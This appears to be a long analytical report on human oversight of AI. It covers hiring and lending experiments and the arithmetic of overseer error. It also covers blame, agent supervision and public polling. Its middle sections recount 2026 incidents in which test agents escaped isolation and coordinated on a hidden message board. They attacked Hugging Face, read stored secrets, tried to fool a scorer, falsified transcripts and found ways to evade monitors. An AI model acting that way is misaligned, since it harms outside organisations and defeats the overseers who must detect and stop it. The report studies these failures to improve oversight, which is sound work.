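Professionals without AI did no better than choosing at random, and having an AI did not improve their choices. The table probably exaggerates what they lost, because the researchers trained the models on the same pool of applicants that the professionals chose from and did not test them on a separate set.

The discriminatory AI changed who got hired and who got loans. Professionals without AI tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared. With the discriminatory AI, it turned into a preference for men, and the professionals also became less likely to choose Italians. The discriminatory AI influenced each decision only weakly, but it always favoured the same groups, so its effect added up to discrimination over thousands of choices.

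JRC describes the gender result more mildly than Gaudeul and colleagues do. It reports that both kinds of AI reduced discrimination against men, but that men who used the discriminatory AI ended up biased against women. The fair AI did not remove German professionals' preference for German applicants.

In a study by Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with an AI as without one. The professionals seem to have carried on choosing much as they would have anyway, rather than becoming more prejudiced when they had advice to reject. This reading differs slightly from that of Gaudeul and colleagues, who conclude that the professionals overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences.

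The professionals also had little idea how the AI affected them. JRC found no significant relationship between whether people said they had relied on the AI and whether they had followed it. People who used the discriminatory AI rated it as no less fair than others rated the fair AI, even though the researchers had told them how it worked. An organisation would therefore learn very little by asking its overseers whether they use an AI system critically.

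The experiment is only a partial test of Article 14. The stakes were a few euros, and the professionals could not interview an applicant or check a reference. They saw the same six facts that the discriminatory AI used, so they had only their own judgement to correct it with. About a third of the people who entered the survey failed questions about the instructions and were excluded, so those who remained probably understood the task better than most.

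### When oversight reduces errors

An overseer can catch many errors and still make the final decisions worse, because she may also overrule correct outputs. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 (5%) wrong. The overseer corrects 40% of these errors, or 200, leaving 300. But she also wrongly overrides 2% of the 9,500 correct decisions, which adds 190 errors. The total is now 490, only ten fewer than without her.

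If she spent two minutes on each decision, the review would take about 333 hours, or 33 hours for each error removed.

She would still look like an active overseer, because she would have overridden the AI 390 times, and some of the guidance that Green surveyed treats regular disagreement with an algorithm as a sign of meaningful oversight. But only 200 of those overrides, about 51%, would have been right.

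In general, let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the overseer corrects, and *w* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. Oversight reduces the number of errors only if

*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*).

With an error rate of 5%, oversight helps only if *c* is more than 19 times *w*. In the example it is 20 times *w*, so oversight only just helps. If the overseer wrongly overrode 2.2% of correct outputs instead of 2%, she would do more harm than good.

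The test gets harder to pass as AI improves. The table shows what happens to 10,000 decisions if the overseer's skill stays the same:

| AI error rate | Errors without an overseer | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors with an overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 800 | 160 | 1,360 |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 190 | 490 |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 198 | 258 |

The overseer prevents nearly a third of the worst system's errors, but with the best system she more than doubles the number of errors. A real overseer might learn to override a better system less often, but she would then have fewer chances to practise spotting its errors.

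The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. If missing an AI error is *k* times as bad as wrongly overriding a correct output, oversight is worth having when *k* × *c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*). For the system with a 1% error rate, *k* has to be about five or more. In cancer screening, where a missed tumour may be far worse than an unnecessary second scan, an overseer who increases the number of errors could still be worthwhile. An organisation can estimate *c* and *w* by planting known errors among the cases the overseer reviews, and then decide which mistakes matter most.

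### Control over the last step only

The calculation also assumes that the AI influences decisions only through an output that somebody can accept or reject. Surati and colleagues found that it often influences them earlier. They interviewed 22 US recruiters between September and December 2025 about generative AI, the kind that writes text and summaries. The recruiters believed they had the final say in hiring, and formally they did.

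By then, however, AI tools had often helped to define job qualifications, write interview scoring criteria and summarise what candidates said. A recruiter who read a summary could reject the candidate, but she could not easily notice that the summary had left out his best answer. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override an output, but that power does not help with something they never see.

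Many of the recruiters also had little choice about using AI. Some had managers who demanded it, and some felt they needed it because applicants were using AI too. The recruiters reported only marginal gains in efficiency. Surati and colleagues also saw signs that recruiters, especially junior ones, were losing skills, so they may become worse at oversight the longer they do it.

This evidence comes from only 22 people who were willing to talk. The researchers found 19 of them by contacting 560 people on LinkedIn, and the other three through personal contacts and referrals. The researchers relied on what recruiters remembered and did not compare AI summaries with the original interviews. The study shows how AI can influence a decision before an overseer reaches it, but not how often that changes who gets a job.

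### Does oversight make bad systems acceptable?

There is less evidence for Green's claim that oversight rules legitimise flawed systems than for his claim about people's abilities. His best example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court knew of doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness but allowed judges to consider its scores as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score.

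Green objects that this reasoning is self-defeating. There is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence. If the score may change a sentence, the judge's discretion protects the defendant only if judges can tell when the score is wrong, and the evidence suggests that they often can't.

The court used human oversight to justify a tool it had doubts about, but the case doesn't show that it would have banned the tool without it. Green also does not measure whether oversight rules lead governments to adopt more algorithms or worse ones.

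There is better evidence that oversight makes individuals more willing to use AI. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an online experiment in which participants chose between recommendations from an algorithm and equally accurate ones from a person. When they had to hand over the decision completely, 66% chose the algorithm, and the share was seven percentage points higher when they could monitor and adjust the recommendations. This is consistent with the finding by Dietvorst and colleagues described earlier.

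Their adjustments made the final decisions less accurate. They were less likely to correct the worst recommendations than the better ones, and made smaller corrections when they did.

Even when people's adjustments make an algorithm less accurate, overall errors can fall if people use it more and it still makes fewer errors than they do. Suppose people make errors in 10% of decisions and an algorithm in 5%. If 66% of decisions go to the algorithm, the overall error rate is 6.7%. If letting people adjust the algorithm raises that share to 73%, overall errors fall only when the adjustments add less than about half a percentage point to the algorithm's error rate. An increase in use as small as the one in the experiment can therefore offset only a small loss of accuracy.

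The public also seems to find decisions more acceptable when people take part in them. In *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (Starke and Lünich, 2020), a survey experiment with 572 people, respondents tended to see decisions by an algorithm alone as illegitimate. When politicians and algorithms made decisions together, respondents rated the process and results about as highly as those of existing EU decision-making, but they thought the existing system gave citizens more say.

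These respondents rated a description of who decides and had no way of knowing whether the politicians would catch the algorithm's errors. Their answers concern perceived legitimacy, and an overseer who never corrected anything might have received the same ratings. This gives some support to Green's concern, because a human overseer could reassure the public without increasing actual control.

### Who gets the blame

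Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect, even though the match was clearly wrong. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the officers' investigation. Green recounts that the police chief also blamed the investigation and disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief insisted that facial recognition had not failed, although by his own account the system was wrong 96% of the time.

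In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can be blamed for its failures despite having had little control over it. She calls this person a moral crumple zone because they absorb blame that would otherwise fall on the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

The officers in Detroit had some control, since they could have looked for other evidence before making an arrest. Green accepts that they should have investigated more thoroughly. But they had not chosen to buy an unreliable system or to use it almost exclusively on Black suspects, and disciplining them did not address those choices.

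*The Existence of Manual Mode Increases Human Blame for AI Mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, 2024) found that people blame a human more for an AI's mistake if the human could in theory have taken over, even when the person lacked the time or ability to do so, as in a sudden crash of a self-driving car. People still wanted a manual mode, even when it cost more and the AI was more efficient.

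An oversight rule can therefore make the overseer responsible without giving her control, as Gaube and colleagues warned. At the invoice company described earlier, managers could ask why a clerk did not press the stop button, even though she had noticed the bad payment too late to stop it. The company would then have less reason to fix the delay.

### Green's alternative: institutional oversight

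Green proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm before using it, a process he calls institutional oversight. He does not want governments to let algorithms decide alone.

The agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable at all. Green would ban police facial recognition, for instance, because he thinks it would remain unjust even if it were accurate. For other uses, the agency would consider how far the decision calls for judgement about individual circumstances and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

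- If the decision needs little judgement and tests show that the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can make most or all of the decision.
- If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it.
- In the two mixed cases, people should decide, and the algorithm should play a part only if rigorous research shows that it helps them.

Any agency that plans to rely on overseers would need evidence that they can do the job. Green suggests running laboratory experiments with ordinary people, then with the staff who would use the system, and monitoring the system once it is in use. The agency would then publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. He points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

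Green's proposal would put responsibility on the people who choose the system, and it would have forced Detroit's police leaders to defend theirs before adopting it. But experiments and public hearings take time, during which an agency may go on making worse decisions without the algorithm. Green also offers much less evidence for his proposal than he demands for human oversight. A council could approve a long report as carelessly as a clerk approves a risk score. His demand for evidence before adoption is still reasonable, because it doesn't depend on public review working well.

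### People who supervise AI agents

Suppose a developer's AI coding agent proposes 300 actions a day. Spending 20 seconds on each approval takes her 100 minutes, and 20 seconds may not be enough to understand a change to a complicated program. If she approves everything at a glance, she keeps her formal authority but gives up most of her actual control.

Some developers seem to change how they supervise AI agents as they gain experience. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of how people use its coding agent, reports that experienced users let the agent run without approving each action about twice as often as new users did, but also interrupted it more often. They appear to have moved from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong.

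This could be a sensible use of their attention or a sign of growing complacency. Interruptions show that experienced users were still paying attention, but not how many errors they missed. The figures also come from a company describing its own product.

The condition for useful oversight helps explain why approving everything is a poor strategy. If 1% of an agent's actions are wrong and a developer performs as well as the overseer in the table, she stops 40 bad actions and 198 good ones in every 10,000. Her oversight is worthwhile only if a bad action does at least five times as much harm as a needless interruption. This is true of deleting a customer database but not of misnaming a variable, which she can fix in a minute.

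It makes sense to require human approval for actions that are hard or impossible to undo, and to rely on limits, automatic tests and backups for the rest. This works only if somebody can tell in advance which actions are dangerous. Harm can also build up from minor actions, as Baum and colleagues warned.

### When oversight works

The child welfare office that Green mentions is in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its staff take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and use an algorithm's risk score to help decide which families to investigate. Green cites a 2020 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, which found that a fault in the software had given staff some incorrect scores. Staff were less likely to follow the algorithm when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

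Staff in Allegheny had information that the algorithm lacked, because they heard what the caller was alleging. The professionals in the JRC experiment had no such extra information, which may be the most important difference between the two cases. An overseer with only the same information as the system has to perform the same task better than it does, while one who knows something more can notice when its answer doesn't fit.

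People overseeing an AI system also need time, because extra information is no use to someone who can't stop to consider it. How they use that time also matters. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm when they had to reach a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. A radiologist does this by reading a scan before looking at the software's marks. This takes longer than checking the marks alone, so an organisation that brings in AI mainly to save time will be tempted to skip the first reading.

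Skill depends on practice and feedback. After the JRC experiment, the researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals, who complained that they never learned whether their own decisions or the AI's were correct. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override. Without feedback, even an experienced professional cannot discover that she overrides the AI in the wrong cases. Surati and colleagues' findings suggest that people also risk losing the ability to do a task well once AI does most of it.

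An overseer also needs authority over the system as well as its individual outputs. In Allegheny, staff could act against a score they disagreed with. The recruiters could reject any candidate, but many could not decide whether to use AI. If an overseer can only correct a recurring error case by case, the system will keep making it until someone with more power changes or withdraws the system.

Even an overseer with time, information, skill and authority may not share the rule's purpose. The professionals the JRC researchers interviewed saw themselves as representing their employers and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. An overseer with real control over a hiring system can use that control to prevent discrimination, or to discriminate if her employer prefers a certain kind of candidate.

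## Did AI companies control their systems in 2026 as well as they believed?

OpenAI had less control over its AI agents in 2026 than it thought. In July, agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI took nine days to find out that its agents were responsible. Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed incidents from their tests. OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their training, and OpenAI held back a new model. This shows that the two companies could stop their systems when they decided to, but they were worse at recognising in time that they needed to.

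AI companies have expert staff, monitoring tools and the power to change a system or switch it off, which many of the overseers described earlier lack. If actual control (A) falls short of perceived control (P) even at these companies, giving overseers more training and authority won't be enough to close the gap.

### When the companies knew, and when they told others

The table lists when a company learned of an incident separately from when it told people. A company that learns late has failed to notice something, but one that learns early and tells people late may have an accurate view of its own control while everyone else's is out of date. "By" before a date means that somebody found out no later than that date.

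| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the company knew | When those affected knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face's own monitoring | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's part in it) |
| OpenAI's agents on an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | By October |
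| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | From April | By 30 July | Unclear | 30 July |
| Fourth Anthropic incident | Unclear | By 10 September | Unclear | By 10 September |
| Google's Gemini test | May | By September | Unclear | September |
| OpenAI research model reaches the internet | 20 September | 20 September | Unclear | By 25 September |

OpenAI told the Australian government about the incident involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, 84 days after it happened. OpenAI had learned of it in August, 44 to 74 days after it happened, and took another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. It may have needed some of that time to work out what its agents had done. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that four Australian government bodies were among those notified because OpenAI's agents had gone too far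 on their websites during training and testing. NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* reports that OpenAI has since conceded that some models "did not have the ideal restrictions applied".

According to Anthropic, its model Claude "gained unauthorized access" to three outside organisations on three occasions during testing (CBS News, *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing*, 2026). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that Anthropic had misconfigured the tests, which dated back to April. Anthropic presumably believed it had set them up correctly, so these cases also suggest that P was too high.

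In September, Anthropic announced a fourth case. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) describes it as another instance of Anthropic's model accessing outside systems without authorisation. Either Anthropic's first search missed this case, or it happened after the July announcement and the first round of fixes did not prevent it.

Google confirmed in September that an incident had occurred during a May test of its Gemini model. Google may have noticed the problem in May or only much later, so the four-month delay is weak evidence of what it believed about its safeguards. Meta also said that one of its models had hacked real systems in testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

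### The warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI has published far more about the Hugging Face attack than any company has about the other incidents. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described its test environment as "highly isolated". It wrote this after the attack, so the phrase is weak evidence of what its staff had believed beforehand. Their decisions are better evidence, and the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives dates for several of them:

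- Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using the internet when they should not have been able to. The team also saw an agent using an improvised message board.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after another alert, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline that day and strengthened its defences.
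- On 7 July, OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests. Agents reached the public internet the next day.

The company restarted the tests on 7 July, which it would hardly have done if it had thought its agents could soon attack an outside organisation. Its staff had found and corrected a real fault, which probably made them more confident, but the agents found another way out almost immediately.

It is also hard to say when OpenAI as a company knew about the message board. Someone there had the relevant information six weeks before the attack. A team had seen the board in May, and responders had seen it in June. But in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents, who most needed this information, did not know the board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered.

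Companies may have been overconfident partly because older models had behaved better. In a July post about a model that could work for long periods, OpenAI wrote that previous models would stop when they met a restriction, whereas this one "often kept trying". A weak restriction can seem effective until a model tries to get around it. Kasneci and Kasneci's "calibration debt" builds up in much the same way.

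METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

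Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems, and announced the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI did not know at the time that its own agents were the attackers.

OpenAI discovered the connection to Hugging Face only because its agents had also begun attacking OpenAI. An alert about unusual activity on its internal systems arrived at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. OpenAI linked this activity to Hugging Face and informed the company on 20 July, then told the public on 21 July.

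Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of research models that drove the attack. OpenAI then found one more version, which it shut down on 29 July. For up to six days, anyone who relied on the first report would have wrongly believed that the shutdown was complete.

### Noticing, deciding and stopping

A company can have a reliable way to stop its agents and still have poor control over them. For an intervention to succeed, people have to notice the problem in time, decide to act and then take an action that works. Let *n* be the chance that they notice, *d* the chance that they decide to act once they have noticed, and *s* the chance that the action works once they take it. Actual control is then

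A = *n* × *d* × *s*.

Suppose a company notices 80% of serious problems in time, acts on 70% of those and succeeds in 95% of the cases where it acts. Its actual control is 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.95, or about 53%. If the company has tested only its shutdown procedure, its managers may mistake that procedure's 95% success rate for their overall control, which they would then overestimate by 42 percentage points.

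OpenAI's monitoring detected signs of trouble before the attack, with alerts on 27 June and 5 July. Staff decided not to act on the first alert, and their 5 July fix held for only a few days, so better monitoring alone would not have been enough.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. It expects them to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Under such a rule, the staff on duty on 27 June would have needed a reason to continue the test. The change should raise *d*, provided that staff don't start dismissing alerts because too many are false.

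### Training pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the attack. Its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for successful results, were still on hold on 18 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI wrote in an August post that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work that month, according to one unnamed source in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*.

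Anthropic took similar steps. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), it announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), by the Press Trust of India, dates the incident to 20 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI announced the resumption on 23 October, so for three weeks the public could have believed that training was still paused.

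During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its strengthened research environments. The agents found faults that let them escape their restrictions and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training. This is a better test of control than a written assurance because a company can learn from it that its controls are weaker than it believed, as OpenAI did here.

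OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). Holding back a model costs a company sales, so the decision is stronger evidence of control than a promise to be careful.

It is evidence of control over releases, though. A test before release protects customers, but it doesn't protect outsiders if the model escapes during the test. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

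### Overestimated control, or correction at work?

The incidents could show that companies overestimated their control. They could also show that detection and correction worked, since companies test models to find dangerous behaviour before customers encounter it. OpenAI received several alerts, told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, published a detailed account and stopped valuable work, which it could not have done without some control.

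But the July test was supposed to measure how well the models could hack without letting them hack anybody. It revealed something useful about the systems, but it was not a successful test. The agents had finished their attack a week before OpenAI knew about it, and Hugging Face, which had not agreed to any of this, detected and stopped the attack on its own systems. For July, the evidence clearly favours the first reading. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

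OpenAI appears to have done better in September than in June. The internet access was limited, and the company stopped the training run, whereas in June it had let the test continue. This is weak evidence that actual control (A) had risen, because the two incidents involved different models and the second began with a configuration error after two months of security work.

OpenAI's tests of its own defences also had mixed results. In a statement quoted by The Tribune, the company wrote that it had not found any way for agents to get online that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That does not rule out a route that is harder to exploit. A day before OpenAI published the statement, METR and Redwood Research reported new weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.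 The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but that they had not verified the fixes.

So the companies could correct faults they understood, but they had found a smaller share of the faults than they believed. In that situation, one would expect a second failure soon after a repair.

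### Why a company's own measurements can mislead it

An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. Suppose a model breaks its limits in 2% of real tasks but never does so in tests that look like tests, which make up 80% of the total. It will break its limits about four times in 1,000 tests and about 20 times in 1,000 real tasks. Even if the company runs the tests perfectly, it could underestimate the rate of violations by a factor of five.

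The Hugging Face agents behaved worse, not better, under OpenAI's testing, and their behaviour depended on how they expected the test to work. METR found that agents put great effort into fooling an automated check of their methods, although METR understands that OpenAI had not built one. A test can therefore change the behaviour it is meant to measure, for better or worse.

The tasks can be faulty too. The test that led to the attack has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI intended the test to measure hacking skill, but it partly measured what OpenAI's models do when they cannot succeed honestly.

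OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it applies to its products. When it later added the instructions and software that surround its models in normal use, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold. This result is reassuring about customers' use, but not about research environments where the safeguards are switched off. OpenAI also calls some of these experiments preliminary, and it designed the measurement itself after the attack.

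Companies also monitor models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. This was useful in July, when OpenAI found that its models wrote very openly about their attempts to deceive the automated scorer. But reviewers who search written reasoning for deception will mostly find the cases a model wrote about, so they can't conclude that models always write down their deception.

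Records of what agents did can also be wrong. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Both findings can be true if the transcripts and the logs are separate records, in which case anyone investigating an incident needs to know which one they are reading.

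OpenAI claims that its present system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack. This is plausible, but the company already knew what to look for when it made the claim. A fair test would use incidents that the system's designers had not seen and would count its false alarms. Even an early alert might not have stopped the attack, since the test continued after one arrived on 27 June, two weeks before the attack.

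OpenAI and METR disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that they were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. If OpenAI is wrong about the cause, it may fix the wrong problem. METR's account also has limits. Its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, the company chose the period they could examine, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

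### What a few incidents can't show about rates

These cases do not show how often AI companies lose control of their systems, or which company loses it most often. They became public because somebody noticed them and a company disclosed them, and companies differ in how hard they look. Suppose two companies each have 100 incidents a year. One searches thoroughly and reports 90, while the other hardly searches and reports five. The second looks 18 times safer, although it has just as many incidents and knows less about them.

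OpenAI reported more unauthorised activity by its models as its search continued. On 28 July, it mentioned "a small number of cases" in which models had used exposed credentials to enter accounts on other services. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. The second figure covers more kinds of activity, so the two are not directly comparable. At that time, OpenAI was still searching about 50 petabytes of data, and the attack on Hugging Face remained the most severe incident it had found.

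METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Logs would improve the count of incidents, but calculating a rate would also require a denominator, such as the number of tasks agents carried out with access to software tools.

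Failure rates are hard to estimate even when the total number of agents is known. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments, and about 700 of them, a few per cent at most, attacked Hugging Face. But the agents recruited and helped one another, so the 700 were not independent failures. If the first few had never made contact, there might have been no attack, and with a larger experiment there might have been thousands of attackers. The 700 agents therefore count as something close to a single event in an estimate of how often such attacks happen.

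## Does the public think humans control AI, and do laws reassure it?

Most Americans want humans to control AI, and most feel they personally have little say over it. It is harder to tell whether they think anybody controls it, because pollsters usually ask about worry, trust or support for rules instead. Most people in Britain expect that laws would make them more comfortable with AI. There is much weaker evidence that an existing law, such as the EU's AI Act, has reassured people.

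### Asking people about control

The survey question closest to perceived control (P) comes from California Insider's *Survey reveals growing concerns about artificial intelligence*. About 11% of respondents thought humans could maintain control over increasingly advanced AI systems, 69% disagreed, and 20% were neutral or unsure. The respondents were the outlet's own readers, so the poll is weak evidence of what Americans in general believe.

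Better samples exist for a narrower question, whether people feel they control the use of AI in their own lives. The Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025. According to New Space Economy, a website that summarised the results, 57% felt they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, and 13% felt they had a great deal or quite a bit. The share who wanted more control rose from 55% in 2024 to 61%.

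Pew also surveyed 3,488 US adults about AI in healthcare. Fierce Healthcare's *53% of US adults feel they have no say* reports that 53% felt they had little or no control over its use in their own care, and 46% were unsure whether it had been used at all.

These questions are about whether people can keep AI out of their lives, not whether anybody could stop an AI system that went wrong. The answers are probably accurate. A patient can refuse treatment, but she can't retrain the software that marks her head scan, and she may not know it exists. A publicity campaign that convinced her she had more say, without giving her any, would make her belief less accurate.

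### Wanting control is different from believing in it

Many polls ask how much people want AI to be under control. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten US adults in an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. People could give that answer because they think humans are losing control, or because they think humans have control and want them to keep it.

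AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely US voters from online opt-in panels, conducted on 10 and 11 June. Respondents agreed or disagreed with three statements:

- The most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch (86% agreed).
- Humans losing control of increasingly powerful AI is a serious risk, and Congress should see that somebody deals with it (84%).
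- Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control (82%).

People tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, especially when the alternative sounds reckless, so these figures are probably somewhat too high. The second statement also combines two claims, so a voter who thinks the risk is serious but distrusts Congress has no good way to answer.

The off-switch statement did not specify how the switch would work. The AI Policy Institute lists several options, including restricting access to computing hardware, withdrawing a model from its users and cutting the power to a data centre. These methods would work at different speeds and against different failures. A lawmaker could offer voters a visible stop button like the one at the invoice company, but voters asked for a switch that is guaranteed to work. Such a guarantee is hard to provide, as OpenAI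 found in July when its shutdown missed one version of a research model.

People also want humans involved for reasons other than accuracy. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 81% of Americans would want both a person and an AI to read medical scans, even if AI had been proven more accurate. Some may expect the two together to do better than either alone. As the earlier calculation shows, whether they do depends on whether the person corrects more errors than she adds.

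### Why worry is a poor measure of perceived control

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Such concern depends on how likely people think a dangerous situation is, as well as on whether they think humans could control AI, so the 73% figure doesn't measure how many Americans think humans can't control AI.

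Suppose Ana thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI system will one day attempt something catastrophic, and a 95% chance that people would stop it, so she puts the risk of catastrophe at 2.5%. Ben thinks an attempt is only 1% likely, but that people would have just a 50% chance of stopping it, so he puts the risk at 0.5%. Ana has five times as much reason to worry as Ben, although she is far more confident in human control.

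People may worry more about humans misusing AI than about losing control of it. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports the same order in a poll of 2,051 people from 16 to 18 September. A working off switch does little against misuse if the person misusing the system controls the switch.

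Loss of control is also not necessarily people's main worry about AI. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) reports that voters who had to choose leaned towards economic disruption as the bigger worry over AI falling out of human control, but it gives no percentages for this comparison.

In a Quinnipiac poll published in September, after a summer of incidents at AI companies, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. That question is about daily life rather than runaway agents, so views about control could still have changed.

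More Americans did come to see AI as a political priority. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of Americans naming AI among their top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October. The incidents may have contributed to this rise, but so may worries about jobs and data centres.

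### Trust in AI companies

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3% trusted them a lot. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Gallup asked about businesses in general, most of which buy AI rather than build it, so its figure can't be used to track trust in AI companies.

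Distrusting a company is also different from doubting its control over its AI. One person might believe the company can stop its AI whenever it likes but would rather make money. Another might think the company's leaders are honest but unable to manage what they have built. Both would tell a pollster they have little trust, but the first needs a rule that changes the company's incentives, while the second needs better technical safeguards.

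### Wanting rules without trusting the regulator

Support for AI regulation is broad. Navigator found in October that 66% of Americans wanted more of it, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Even among people who said they loved AI, 57% wanted more regulation. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

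A differently worded question produced a smaller majority. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 59% of respondents wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. Rutgers surveyed 5,154 people in July and August 2026, but did not select them at random.

The AI Policy Institute's survey shows how much the answer can depend on the choices people are given:

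| Proposed ban | Alternative offered | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI more powerful than today's, until research proves it safe | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| AI more powerful than today's, until research proves it safe | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Local data centres | Data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Local data centres | Data centres with AI safety rules | 38% | 47% |

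The most consistent finding is that respondents rejected having no rules at all. It is less clear whether Americans want to ban more powerful AI, since the first row could support the claim that they do and the second the claim that they don't. Support for "mandatory safety standards" doesn't mean voters would support every law that contains some, because they may have only a loose idea of what the standards would require.

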